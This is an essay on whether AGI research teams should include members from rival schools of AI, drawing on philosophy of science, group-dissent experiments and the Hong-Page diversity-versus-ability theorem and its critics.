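# Should AGI development teams span rival schools of thought? The arguments and the historical record

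## What it means for a team to span rival schools of thought

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed method for building one. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about what intelligence is and how a machine could acquire it. These disagreements have divided them into schools of thought, and some researchers think the other schools are working on the wrong problem. Anyone assembling a team to build AGI therefore has to decide whether to hire from one school or several.

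Researchers define AGI in different ways, and the choice of definition favours some schools over others. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2009 workshop of AGI researchers, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) borrowed Nils Nilsson's goal of machines that could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, require only reasoning across a wide range of domains, so a system could be general without being very good, or as capable as a person while thinking quite differently. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last revised in February 2026, lists several readings of "general", including that an AGI can solve whatever people can solve, that it can solve whatever is computable,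 and that it can at least attempt any problem it can represent. Wang observes that the first, human-centred reading makes large language models (systems that learn by predicting text) look like the right path. Its critics object that it judges intelligence by outward behaviour. The definition in the opening sentence above is close to Nilsson's. It sets a standard of performance but leaves open how the machine meets it, so different schools can use it, though it is not quite neutral between them.

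A school of thought is a group of researchers who share assumptions about what intelligence is, which methods can produce it and what counts as progress. Differing assumptions about progress are one reason Adams and colleagues chose not to propose a contest for AGI systems. Any contest has to rank some tasks above others, and the ranking would attract or repel researchers according to their scientific approach. Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) offer a workable test for the boundary of a school in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*. They required each possible successor to today's dominant approach to be "bounded", meaning that some research projects fit it and others do not. The belief that intelligence needs a body passes this test because it rules out much of what AI companies now do, whereas the belief that intelligence is complicated fails because it rules out no project.

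A mixed team has members from different schools of thought. A team whose members all share one school's assumptions is a single-school team, even if they come from different disciplines.

### The main schools of AI

A panel of the field's main scholarly society, AAAI (2025), gave what it called a "cartoon view" of AI's history, with two distinct paradigms, one built on explicit knowledge and the other on learning in artificial neural networks. Researchers in symbolic AI build intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic, on the assumption that thinking is the orderly manipulation of symbols and that people can therefore write down much of what a machine needs to know. The Cyc project, for example, set out to encode at least a million common-sense facts. Connectionists build intelligence from networks of simple units that learn from data, and deep learning is the present form of their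 school. They assume that knowledge can be stored in the strengths of many connections rather than as statements. Jensen and colleagues point out that knowledge stored this way is hard to extract in a form people can read.

Practitioners of probabilistic modelling describe the world in terms of uncertain quantities and the dependencies among them, then revise their estimates as evidence comes in. They assume that intelligence is fundamentally sound inference from incomplete information. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, on the assumption that intelligence consists in pursuing goals well. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is the purest expression of that idea. Its developers, in a description that Wang reproduces, say that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some measure of utility. No computer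 can run AIXI, so it is more a theory of intelligence than a design for a machine.

Brain-inspired researchers reason that the brain is the one working example of general intelligence, so the surest course is to copy its structure. Connectionists also took their first inspiration from the brain, but most are willing to depart from biology whenever something else works better. The brain-inspired school was large until recently. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects in 2020, and the four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-inspired projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Wang cautions that some biological detail may be neither possible nor necessary to reproduce.

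People who build hybrid systems assume that no single mechanism is enough and that different mechanisms can work together. The best-known example is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. Combining them is difficult, as Jensen and colleagues explain, because a network works with continuous quantities and a logic program with discrete symbols, so the builders need a way to translate between the two and a rule for handling conflicting outputs. A team can build a hybrid system without spanning rival schools. ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human thought, combines symbolic rules with numerical equations that determine which rule applies at a given moment, but the researchers who work on it mostly share one theory of the mind, so a team of them would be a single-school team. Conversely, a mixed team might build a plain neural network after a long debate.

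Finally, some researchers put their hopes in world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. They assume that an intelligent agent must be able to make such predictions, and that text is a poor source for learning how. Many of them train their systems on video. Advocates of embodied AI hold a related view but think video is not enough either. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI argues that an agent that only watches cannot learn to decide and act for itself.

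Researchers combine all of these techniques with one another. The makers of today's chatbots train a neural network on text and then refine it with reinforcement learning, and few of them would say they had changed schools halfway through. A researcher belongs to a school because of what they assume about intelligence, and the techniques they use are a weak guide to that.

### School, discipline and background

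Most writing about diversity in AI teams concerns something other than schools of thought. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Build a Diverse Team to Solve the AI Riddle*, an account of a project at the financial company Principal, recommends mixing specialists because they tend to see problems through their own disciplines. The case for mixing schools uses similar reasoning, but the article is about differences in training, and the product was a decision aid for financial analysts. Most statistical studies of research teams also measure expertise diversity, meaning differences in members' fields and past work, because degrees and publication records are easier to count than assumptions.

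Social background, such as gender, ethnicity and age, is another kind of difference, and it may affect a group in another way. Huang's *Landscapes and Bandits* distinguishes functional diversity, which covers methods, knowledge and ways of reasoning, from demographic diversity, which covers social identity. Philosophers have tended to model the two separately. In the usual model of functional diversity, people search for the best solution to a problem with different methods, and one can make progress where another is stuck. In a model of demographic diversity by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel, which Huang describes, everyone reasons identically but trusts and copies members of other social groups a little less, which can keep the whole group from rushing to a wrong answer. Huang combined both kinds of diversity in one model and found that the benefits do not simply add up, because demographic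 diversity helped less the more members' methods differed.

This result comes from simulated agents and rests on the empirical premise that people trust and imitate outsiders less. It is still a good reason not to treat evidence about one kind of difference as evidence about another. Huang's category of functional diversity combines school and discipline, which is a drawback here because a physicist and a psychologist may agree completely about what intelligence is while two computer scientists from the same department disagree.

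### Team, organisation and field

Schools of thought can also be mixed at different levels: within a team, an organisation or a whole field. A team is the people who build one system together and have to agree on its design. An organisation, such as a company laboratory, may contain many teams, and a field contains many organisations. If ten teams each follow a different school, the field is varied even though no team is mixed.

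Much of the published argument for variety in AI concerns the field as a whole rather than individual teams. Jensen and colleagues credit public funding agencies with supporting a portfolio of approaches, including neural networks, long before anyone could tell which would succeed. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the research community should pursue multiple goals by multiple paths, and should not assume that consensus is necessary or even desirable. Both arguments could be right even if a laboratory director had no reason to put a logician and a connectionist on the same project.

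Remarks about organisations are easy to misread as remarks about teams. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Fast Company Middle East that Google DeepMind has "incredible diversity within their AI team" and deep experience with alternative approaches. The "team" here is the research staff of a very large laboratory, and it is unclear from the remark whether people from different schools there work on the same system or on separate ones. The same article describes an industry that devotes most of its computing power to refining existing methods. A laboratory could thus employ researchers from several schools but fund the work of only one.

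The level at which a group spans rival schools matters because the supposed benefit and cost of disagreement may arise at different levels. A critic can usefully point out a flaw in a rival's work from another building or country, as long as the rival reads the criticism and takes it seriously. Disagreement mainly delays people who cannot proceed until they agree.

### Two hard cases

Suppose that a team consists of psychologists, physicists and programmers, and that all of them are connectionists. The psychologists know how people learn and where they go wrong, the physicists have mathematics for large systems of interacting parts, and the programmers can tell the others what will actually run. Such people will catch many of one another's mistakes, and anyone who counted their degrees would record a varied team. Yet nobody in the room has much reason to ask whether a machine should hold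 some of its knowledge as explicit statements, because they all settled that question before they met. This is a single-school team with high expertise diversity. (The Parallel Distributed Processing group, which revived connectionism in the 1980s, looks at first sight like a team of this sort.)

The other, harder case is two researchers who both train deep neural networks. One thinks that a large enough network that learns to predict text will become generally intelligent, and the other is sure that it will not. Both positions have prominent defenders. According to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an article about journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, OpenAI's researchers concluded that with enough data and computing power they could do without handcrafted features, symbolic reasoning or modular design. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since discussed the company's decision to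 commit further to text models in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, makes a claim that covers more than text prediction in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Against the narrower claim about text, Browning and LeCun argue that a system trained only on words and sentences will never reach a human level of understanding. Yann LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning, so this is a disagreement within connectionism.

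The boundary test from Jensen and colleagues suggests that this is also a disagreement between schools. A plan to spend a laboratory's whole budget on larger text models fits only one of the two views. The choice of training data also reflects a disagreement about whether intelligence is a command of patterns that text already contains or a grasp of the physical world, which text mostly leaves out. A team that employs both researchers is therefore mixed in its views on text, but it belongs to a single school on learning in neural networks, and neither researcher is likely to bring that up. Because schools nest inside one another in this way, calling a team mixed is informative only if one can name the assumption on which its members differ.

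A disagreement over when AGI will arrive does not by itself put two people in different schools, since they can hold the same view of method and still expect it in different decades. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports a public dispute of this kind among leading figures that January. But researchers also disagree widely about method. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that most respondents to a survey for AAAI's 2025 panel thought scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely to yield AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the survey is better evidence that the division exists than of which side is right.

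### The two claims

Two claims need examining: that a mixed team is better protected against unwarranted assumptions because some of its members do not share them, and that the same differences make it slower to agree. Neither claim has a founding text in AI. Both are scattered across writing that was usually about a field or a workshop rather than a team with a system to build.

In writing on AGI, the closest thing to the first claim is a proposal by Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, to bring 15 to 20 experts together for a structured exercise in charting possible routes. They hoped the exercise would reveal blind spots that AGI designers have trouble seeing in their own designs, and they advised organisations running it to invite well-informed outsiders. Jensen and colleagues give a reason to expect such blind spots: the people who make an approach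 dominant naturally focus on what it can do, and its limits tend to emerge later. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a related case for diverse teams of AI agents rather than human developers.

The 2009 workshop in Tennessee is the best evidence for the second claim. Adams and colleagues recall that the participants began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target. Apart from technical and theoretical problems, the participants thought the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. Drawing on Goertzel's account, Gruetzemacher and Paradice write that participants struggled to agree on a direction partly because each advocated the roadmap that suited their own system.

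The workshop's paper also offers a little evidence on the first claim, and it is mixed. The group, whose members had different approaches, started from an existing list of requirements for AGI. They loosened one inherited assumption, replacing a requirement for a fixed structure for all tasks with one that allows a system to change its own structure as it develops. A group from a single school might conceivably have made the same edit. They also kept the requirement that the system should "realize a symbol system", which is close to a truism to someone from symbolic AI but which many connectionists would call the point in dispute.

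The workshop was not a team either. Its members had rival systems to promote and no common employer to overrule them, which probably made agreement harder than it would be inside a company. But they only had to produce a document, whereas people building a single system soon have to choose how to proceed. The members finished the document by agreeing on a landscape of milestones, borrowed from the stages of child development, and leaving open the routes between them.

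## The argument that rival schools expose hidden assumptions

The case for a mixed team starts from the observation that people seldom question what everyone around them believes. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Every school relies on assumptions that its members do not notice.
2. Some of those assumptions are false, and the error affects the result.
3. Members of a rival school are better placed to notice them.
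4. The team will listen to its dissenting members and act on what they say.

If all four hold, a team that includes rivals has a better chance of finding a mistaken assumption before it has spent years building on it. If any one fails, so does the argument. For example, a laboratory gains nothing from hearing a good objection if it ignores it. Philosophers supplied most of the reasoning, and psychologists have since tested whether groups listen to dissent.

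### Mill, Feyerabend and Longino

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that people who distrust their own judgment tend to put great trust in "the world". But each person's world is only the part they have met, such as their party, church or social class, and which part they meet is a matter of chance. Someone who is a Churchman in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. An AI researcher's views may similarly depend on their choice of doctoral supervisor.

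Mill thought people could correct such errors through both experience and discussion, because few facts are clear without interpretation. In his view, a person can justifiably rely on an opinion after seeking out objections from people "of every variety of opinion". Even mistaken objections are useful, since people understand a truth more clearly after comparing it with an error. Mill added that people would be less sure of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it. About half a century later, Einstein showed that Newton's physics was only approximately right, which strengthens Mill's argument for letting people question it.

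Mill was arguing against governments and majorities that silence opinions. A director who hires only connectionists isn't silencing anyone, so the chapter is a reason for the director to listen to critics, but not a particular reason to hire them.

Paul Feyerabend, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, wanted scientists to go further and develop theories that contradict the accepted one. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) credits him with the idea that some failures of a theory become visible only when scientists compare it with an incompatible rival. His favourite example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The jitter conflicts with the strict nineteenth-century form of the second law of thermodynamics, because the particle keeps drawing motion from the heat of a fluid at an even temperature.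 Feyerabend argued that nobody could have shown this by direct measurement, which would have meant tracking the particle's exact path and the minute amounts of heat it took up. Physicists recognised the conflict only after Einstein used a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to calculate how the particles should move, and Jean Perrin confirmed the calculation.

If Feyerabend was right, someone with a worked-out alternative is more useful to a team than a general sceptic. But supporters and opponents of the molecular theory did not have to work in the same laboratory.

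The philosopher Helen Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* argues that data alone never settle which hypothesis is correct, so researchers need further assumptions to connect the two. A correlation between a hormone and a behaviour, for example, is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one already assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not mere by-products of them. Researchers usually leave such assumptions unstated. Longino therefore treats justification as something a community achieves by exposing its data, reasoning and assumptions to criticism from several perspectives.

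She sets four conditions for such criticism to work. A community needs recognised venues for it. Members have to respond to it and sometimes change their minds. Critics need public standards to appeal to, which are also open to challenge. And participants need what she calls "tempered equality of intellectual authority", meaning roughly that a qualified person's objection counts whatever their rank. In an AI laboratory, a regular design review could serve as the venue and an agreed set of tests as the standard. Equality is harder to arrange, because a lone logician among two hundred connectionists may speak at every review and still have no influence on the design.

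Longino also warns that assumptions shared by every member of a community escape criticism, a danger that a mixed team is supposed to avoid. These assumptions may even gain credit because they appear to have survived effective review. Her remedy is contact with other communities, where suitable ones exist. That supports exposure to rival schools, though the contact could take place at a conference rather than within a team. It also leaves open how wide a range of views to include. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, raises the case of South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki, whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a few scientists who denied the role of HIV. A team must likewise decide which rivals deserve a place, and it will probably judge them by the assumptions it already holds.

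### The fear that neural networks would get stuck

A long dispute over how neural networks learn illustrates the argument in AI. Connectionists train a network by gradient descent. They measure its error on a set of examples, calculate which small change to each connection would reduce the error, make the changes and repeat. The error is like the height of a landscape, and training is like walking downhill. The walk ends at any local minimum, a point where every small step leads up, which may be far above the lowest valley.

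For decades many researchers assumed that large networks would get stuck in poor local minima. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading critics of early neural networks, complained in the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons* that connectionists seemed to think their new training method escaped the basic limits of hill-climbing. In the 1990s and 2000s much of the machine-learning community preferred methods such as support vector machines, which have no poor local minima, so training is sure to reach the global minimum.

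The doubters were connectionists. In their 1986 paper on training networks, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams conceded that local minima might exist, but reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in one much worse than the best solution, and that adding connections seemed to open paths around the barriers. Geometry gives a reason to expect this. The walk ends at a flat point only if the surface curves upward in every direction, and a network with a million connections has a million directions. If each of *n* directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them curved up would be 1 in 2ⁿ. Real networks do not meet that condition exactly, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues gave theoretical and experimental grounds for thinking that flat points with high error are mostly saddle points, from which at least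 one direction leads down.

Working systems had by then persuaded most people. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with about 60 million adjustable values from a random start and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A few years later Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard networks could fit even randomly labelled images almost perfectly, which would be very hard to explain if poor local minima regularly stopped training. Small networks can still get stuck in such minima, so the old worry was wrong mainly for large networks.

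Connectionists saw the weakness in an assumption that other schools relied on, probably because they trained networks every day. But their critics had the 1986 report for 25 years, and few changed their minds until separate groups had built something that worked. The schools also didn't divide cleanly, since some connectionists in the 2000s thought that deep networks were getting stuck and trained them one layer at a time partly for that reason.

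### Objections to the first three premises

Researchers on both sides discussed the local-minimum worry in print, which weakens the premise that schools have assumptions their members do not notice. Similarly, the participants in the 2009 workshop on AGI included their requirement for a symbol system in a published list. Schools often proudly state their founding assumptions. The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, that members leave certain assumptions untested because testing them seems a waste of time. A rival then helps by getting the test done, which requires funding as well as the ability to spot the assumption.

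A false assumption may also do little harm. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and their theory is now a standard example of an error. Yet *Richard Kirwan a [united] Irish man of science in Europe* (2024) notes that people at the time commonly identified phlogiston with electricity, and suggests that they could have developed it into the concept of free electrons. This is speculation, but Longino argues more generally that a community need not drop an assumption merely because someone has shown that it lacks firm support. In her view, members should hold it with less confidence, and abandon it if it conflicts with agreed data or with their other assumptions and goals. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn even thought that shared commitments help scientists make progress. Still, some assumptions in AI are surely both false and costly.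 In the dispute over text prediction, for example, one side must be wrong, and laboratories commit their budgets according to which side they believe.

Kuhn also made the best-known objection to the premise that rivals are well placed to see each other's errors. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that competing schools disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and that they use the same words in different senses, so they partly talk past each other. In chemistry, according to *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026), supporters of phlogiston regarded a metal as a compound of its calx (what we now call its oxide) and phlogiston, whereas supporters of oxygen regarded the calx as a compound of the metal and oxygen. An argument that started from the premise that metals are elements therefore assumed what supporters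 of phlogiston denied. AI researchers have the same trouble with the word "reasoning". One person may mean applying explicit rules and another the ability to reach correct answers, and they can argue for a long time about whether a network does it.

The chemists did sometimes persuade one another. Richard Kirwan, Antoine Lavoisier's main rival in explaining combustion, published an essay defending phlogiston in 1787. The French chemists translated it and replied the following year. Kirwan gave up the theory in 1791, but Joseph Priestley never did. Rivals can evidently understand each other well enough to translate and answer a whole book, but persuasion may take years, and some will never change their minds. Rivals can also share an assumption that neither questions. A logician and a connectionist, for example, may argue for months without either asking whether intelligence needs a body.

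### Do groups listen to dissent?

A researcher hired from another school is both a newcomer and in the minority. *Minority Influence in Organizations* reviews decades of research in which people tended to side with the majority and newcomers quickly adopted their group's norms. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* reviews research showing that some jurors vote with the majority while privately preferring another verdict. It also describes Solomon Asch's finding that people conform to a wrong majority much less once a single other person disagrees with it. One dissenter may therefore make it easier for others to speak.

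A cheaper option is to ask an existing member to argue the rival's case. Heterodox Academy's *All Minus One Classroom Activity Playing the Devils Advocate* reproduces a similar recommendation from Mill, who advised people without real opponents to imagine them and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could devise.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this substitute in two experiments, which she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants discussed by computer, in groups of four, how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant started below $150,000 on a scale that ran from $1 to over $525,000. The experimenters scripted the other members' messages. Two members always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation with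 apparent conviction, or made the same arguments after an experimenter asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every condition. The group either did not know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. Afterwards the participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more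 creative ones, than any of the three kinds of advocate, which did equally badly.

The most surprising result is that advocates did poorly even when they believed what they were saying. This suggests that a laboratory could hire a sincere critic and then lose much of the benefit by making that person its official critic. The "sincere" dissenter was also acting, so the difference came from whether participants believed the dissent was a real opinion.

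These experiments measured what individuals thought and proposed after reading messages, not what groups decided. Two reviews cited in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) did find that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions. In an earlier experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their views. Assigned dissent is therefore probably useful, but less so than real disagreement.

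The 2006 experiment is the better test of whether dissent changes what a group decides. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only six attributes per candidate, chosen so that the best candidate appeared to have three good and three bad, and the others four good and two bad. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. The experimenters asked each student for a preference, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

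| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Members had full information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row matters most here because these groups did better than groups that agreed, even though no member began with the right answer. They talked for longer and brought up more of the facts, which led them to discuss a candidate none of them had favoured. The improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044). It made little difference whether one member disagreed with two others or all three disagreed, which suggests that a team may not need a member from every school. Overall, groups with some disagreement took about 26 minutes, compared with about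 15 for groups that agreed.

An earlier study found no such benefit. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented this kind of task, reported that 12% of groups designed to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups designed to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences, so the study was a weak test.

For the pilot task, the experimenters chose attributes that people readily agreed were good or bad, so the students only needed to share their facts. A dispute between schools is different because a connectionist and a logician may know all the same facts and still disagree about what they mean.

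### Agents that hold two theories at once

Hallgren and colleagues built a computer model of people who have this second kind of disagreement. Their "pluralist" agents hold two theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning substance loses mass, and the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. Under each theory, a pluralist agent estimates how much gas the substance takes up and how its mass changes. It also keeps a separate degree of support for each theory. "Monist" agents have only one set of estimates. When the evidence changes, monists adjust their estimates but cannot represent a change of explanation. This difference follows from how the researchers designed the agents.

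In the first simulation, 16 pluralist agents observed everything and communicated freely. For 80 rounds the burning substance lost mass, and the agents came to favour phlogiston. When the substance then began to gain mass, the new evidence first had to outweigh the support that phlogiston had accumulated. The agents went through a period of uncertainty, which the researchers compare to a scientific crisis, before settling on oxygen.

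The other simulations distinguished between sharing predictions, meaning what an agent would expect to observe if a given theory were true, and sharing support, meaning how strongly the agent favours that theory. In one, eight agents measured only gas and eight measured only mass, while the substance gained mass throughout. Both theories start with the same average prediction for gas, so the gas group had little evidence to choose between them. When the agents shared only predictions, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen, even though the groups were in constant contact. When they also shared their support, both groups favoured oxygen.

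The updating rule explains why. Let *z* be the logarithm of the odds that an agent gives to oxygen over phlogiston. After each round the agent computes

new *z* = (1 − α) × *z* + α × (weighted average of everyone's *z*) + *s*

where α is the weight it gives to shared support and *s* measures how much better the oxygen theory predicted its latest observation. An agent with informative observations gets a large *s* every round, and its *z* climbs. An agent with poor observations gets an *s* close to zero, so it depends on the middle term to change its mind. Without shared support, α is zero and the middle term disappears. Shared predictions can affect *z* only through *s*.

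A final simulation again included the change in evidence. Four agents saw all the evidence, while the other twenty received only weak evidence of the change. When agents shared their support, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they did not, the twenty failed to reach that certainty within the 600 rounds. Sharing predictions alone made the twenty slightly better at predicting but slower to adopt the oxygen theory than with no communication. This is probably because the better-informed agents had also adjusted their estimates under the phlogiston theory to fit the new observations, and sharing these estimates made the failing theory look less bad. Agents who shared both support and predictions switched soonest and predicted better than those who shared only support.

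A rival may therefore be more persuasive if they tell colleagues how strongly the evidence favours their theory as well as what it predicts. But sharing levels of support will spread a mistake just as readily if the confident agents are wrong. The model also leaves out much of what makes real disputes difficult. The researchers supplied both theories in advance, and the agents could not invent others, choose experiments or protect their reputations. All the agents used the same vocabulary, so Kuhn's problem could not arise. Both theories remained available throughout, so the simulations did not test whether a community gains by keeping an unpopular theory alive. Hallgren and colleagues accordingly do not claim to have shown that pluralism improves scientific discovery. Each pluralist agent also considered both theories itself, whereas the members of a mixed team may each be convinced of only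 one.

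## The argument that varied methods find better solutions

Another argument for mixed teams is that two people who use different methods should get further than two who share one, because each may be able to continue from where the other gets stuck. The argument does not depend on anyone being mistaken. Hong and Page (2004) turned this idea into a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

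Both treat a problem as a search landscape, where each location is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. This is like a neural network's error landscape turned upside down, so the aim is to climb. A searcher can climb smooth terrain step by step, but rugged terrain has many false peaks, the equivalent of poor local minima.

### The simulation

Hong and Page arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) that starts at position 194 first checks position 195 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 4 steps ahead of its current position, then 11 steps ahead, then 1 again. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting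 positions.

A team works as a relay. The first member searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and the turn keeps passing round until nobody can improve the solution. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. The researchers ranked them all, put the ten best in one team and picked another ten at random. They also tried teams of twenty, and steps of up to 20. These are the average scores over 50 trials:

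| Setting | Team of the best solvers | Team picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Twenty members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Ten members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams won because the best solvers on a given ring tend to use the same few step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places. The gap narrowed in larger teams because a group of twenty top solvers is more varied than a group of ten.

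However, the solvers on the random teams were only slightly less able than the best ones. In one typical run, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. A director who hires from several schools may have to accept a much larger gap in ability.

### A ring small enough to work by hand

In this example, ten positions form a ring, so position 1 follows position 10. Solver A checks only the position one step ahead, and solver B checks only the position two steps ahead. The last three columns give the value at which each search ends.

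| Starting position | Value there | A alone | B alone | A and B in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 10 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 7 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Average** | | **77** | **76** | **87** |

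From position 6, for example, A climbs to position 7, worth 80, and stops because position 8 is worth only 30. A second copy of A would stop there too, so two copies average 77, the same as one. B checks two positions ahead from position 7 and finds the 100 at position 9. B is therefore a better partner for A than a second A, even though B is the weaker solver. The pair still misses the highest value from half the starting positions, because it gets stuck at positions 4 and 10, which are each worth more than either of the next two positions.

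If the same ten values are in ascending order, from 10 at position 1 to 100 at position 10, A reaches 100 from every starting position on its own, so adding B doesn't improve the result.

### The theorem and Thompson's criticism

For the theorem, Hong and Page assume a finite set of solutions, one of which is the best, and solvers that never finish lower than they started. They add three conditions:

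- **Difficulty:** every solver misses the best solution from at least one starting point.
- **Diversity:** for every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on from it.
- **Uniqueness:** one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem compares two teams of *k* solvers. One is the best *k* of *N* solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and the other is a separate team chosen at random. With probability one, there are values of *N* and *k* for which the random team beats the team of the best.

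The proof first shows that a large enough random team almost always reaches the best solution. If every solver has at least probability *m* of being picked on each draw, the chance that a random team of *k* contains nobody who can move on from a given solution is at most (1 − *m*)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as the team grows. The proof then shows that as *N* grows, the best solver turns up so often that the best *k* are all copies of it. Copies get stuck at the same solutions, and by the difficulty condition they sometimes miss the best one.

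*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, ranked from worst to best. The top solver can get from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth, but not from the second to the third. Another solver can get only from the second to the third. Together they always reach the fourth solution, whereas any number of copies of the top solver would get stuck at the second if they started from the first or second.

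In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is trivial, because it compares a team that includes every solver with a team made up of copies of the best one. In her example, each throw of a die picks one of six solvers. A random team picked by fifty throws will very probably include all six. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so a team of the best fifty picks will be fifty copies of that solver. A company can't hire the same person repeatedly, but Page's book *The Difference* had applied the theorem to choosing two hundred employees from thousands, and had called it as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

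Thompson also found an error in the proof. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving, so the diversity condition does not guarantee progress. Ruling out ties repairs the proof. The theorem also does not cover the simulation it was meant to explain. On a ring of 2,000 positions, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest position unless the highest lies within 20 steps ahead of it. The highest is that close in about one ring in a hundred.

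Some replies defend the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though it values her discussion of randomness. Page's own answer, "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", accompanies an article by Hedtke in The College Fix and presents the result as a set of sufficient conditions. The original paper had already explained that the identical copies come from simplifying the mathematics and that in a fuller version the best solvers are similar rather than identical, which answers part of the complaint about clones. But a director does not have to choose between a group of similar top performers and a randomly selected one. Hong and Page write that an ideal group would consist of able people who also differ.

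### Randomness or variety

Thompson also objected to the simulation. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by the original paper's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the original result came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the teams' success, but that the original measure captures it badly. The measure compares two lists place by place, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same step lengths. Singer instead counts the distinct step lengths in the whole team. In an example from Huang, a pair with the lists (1, 6, 3) and (6, 8, 9) scores 5.

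Thompson printed one pair of teams whose difference looks small or large depending on the measure. By the original measure, her ten best solvers score 120 out of a possible 135 and her ten random solvers score 131. However, the ten best use only 10 of the 20 available step lengths, while the random ten use 19.

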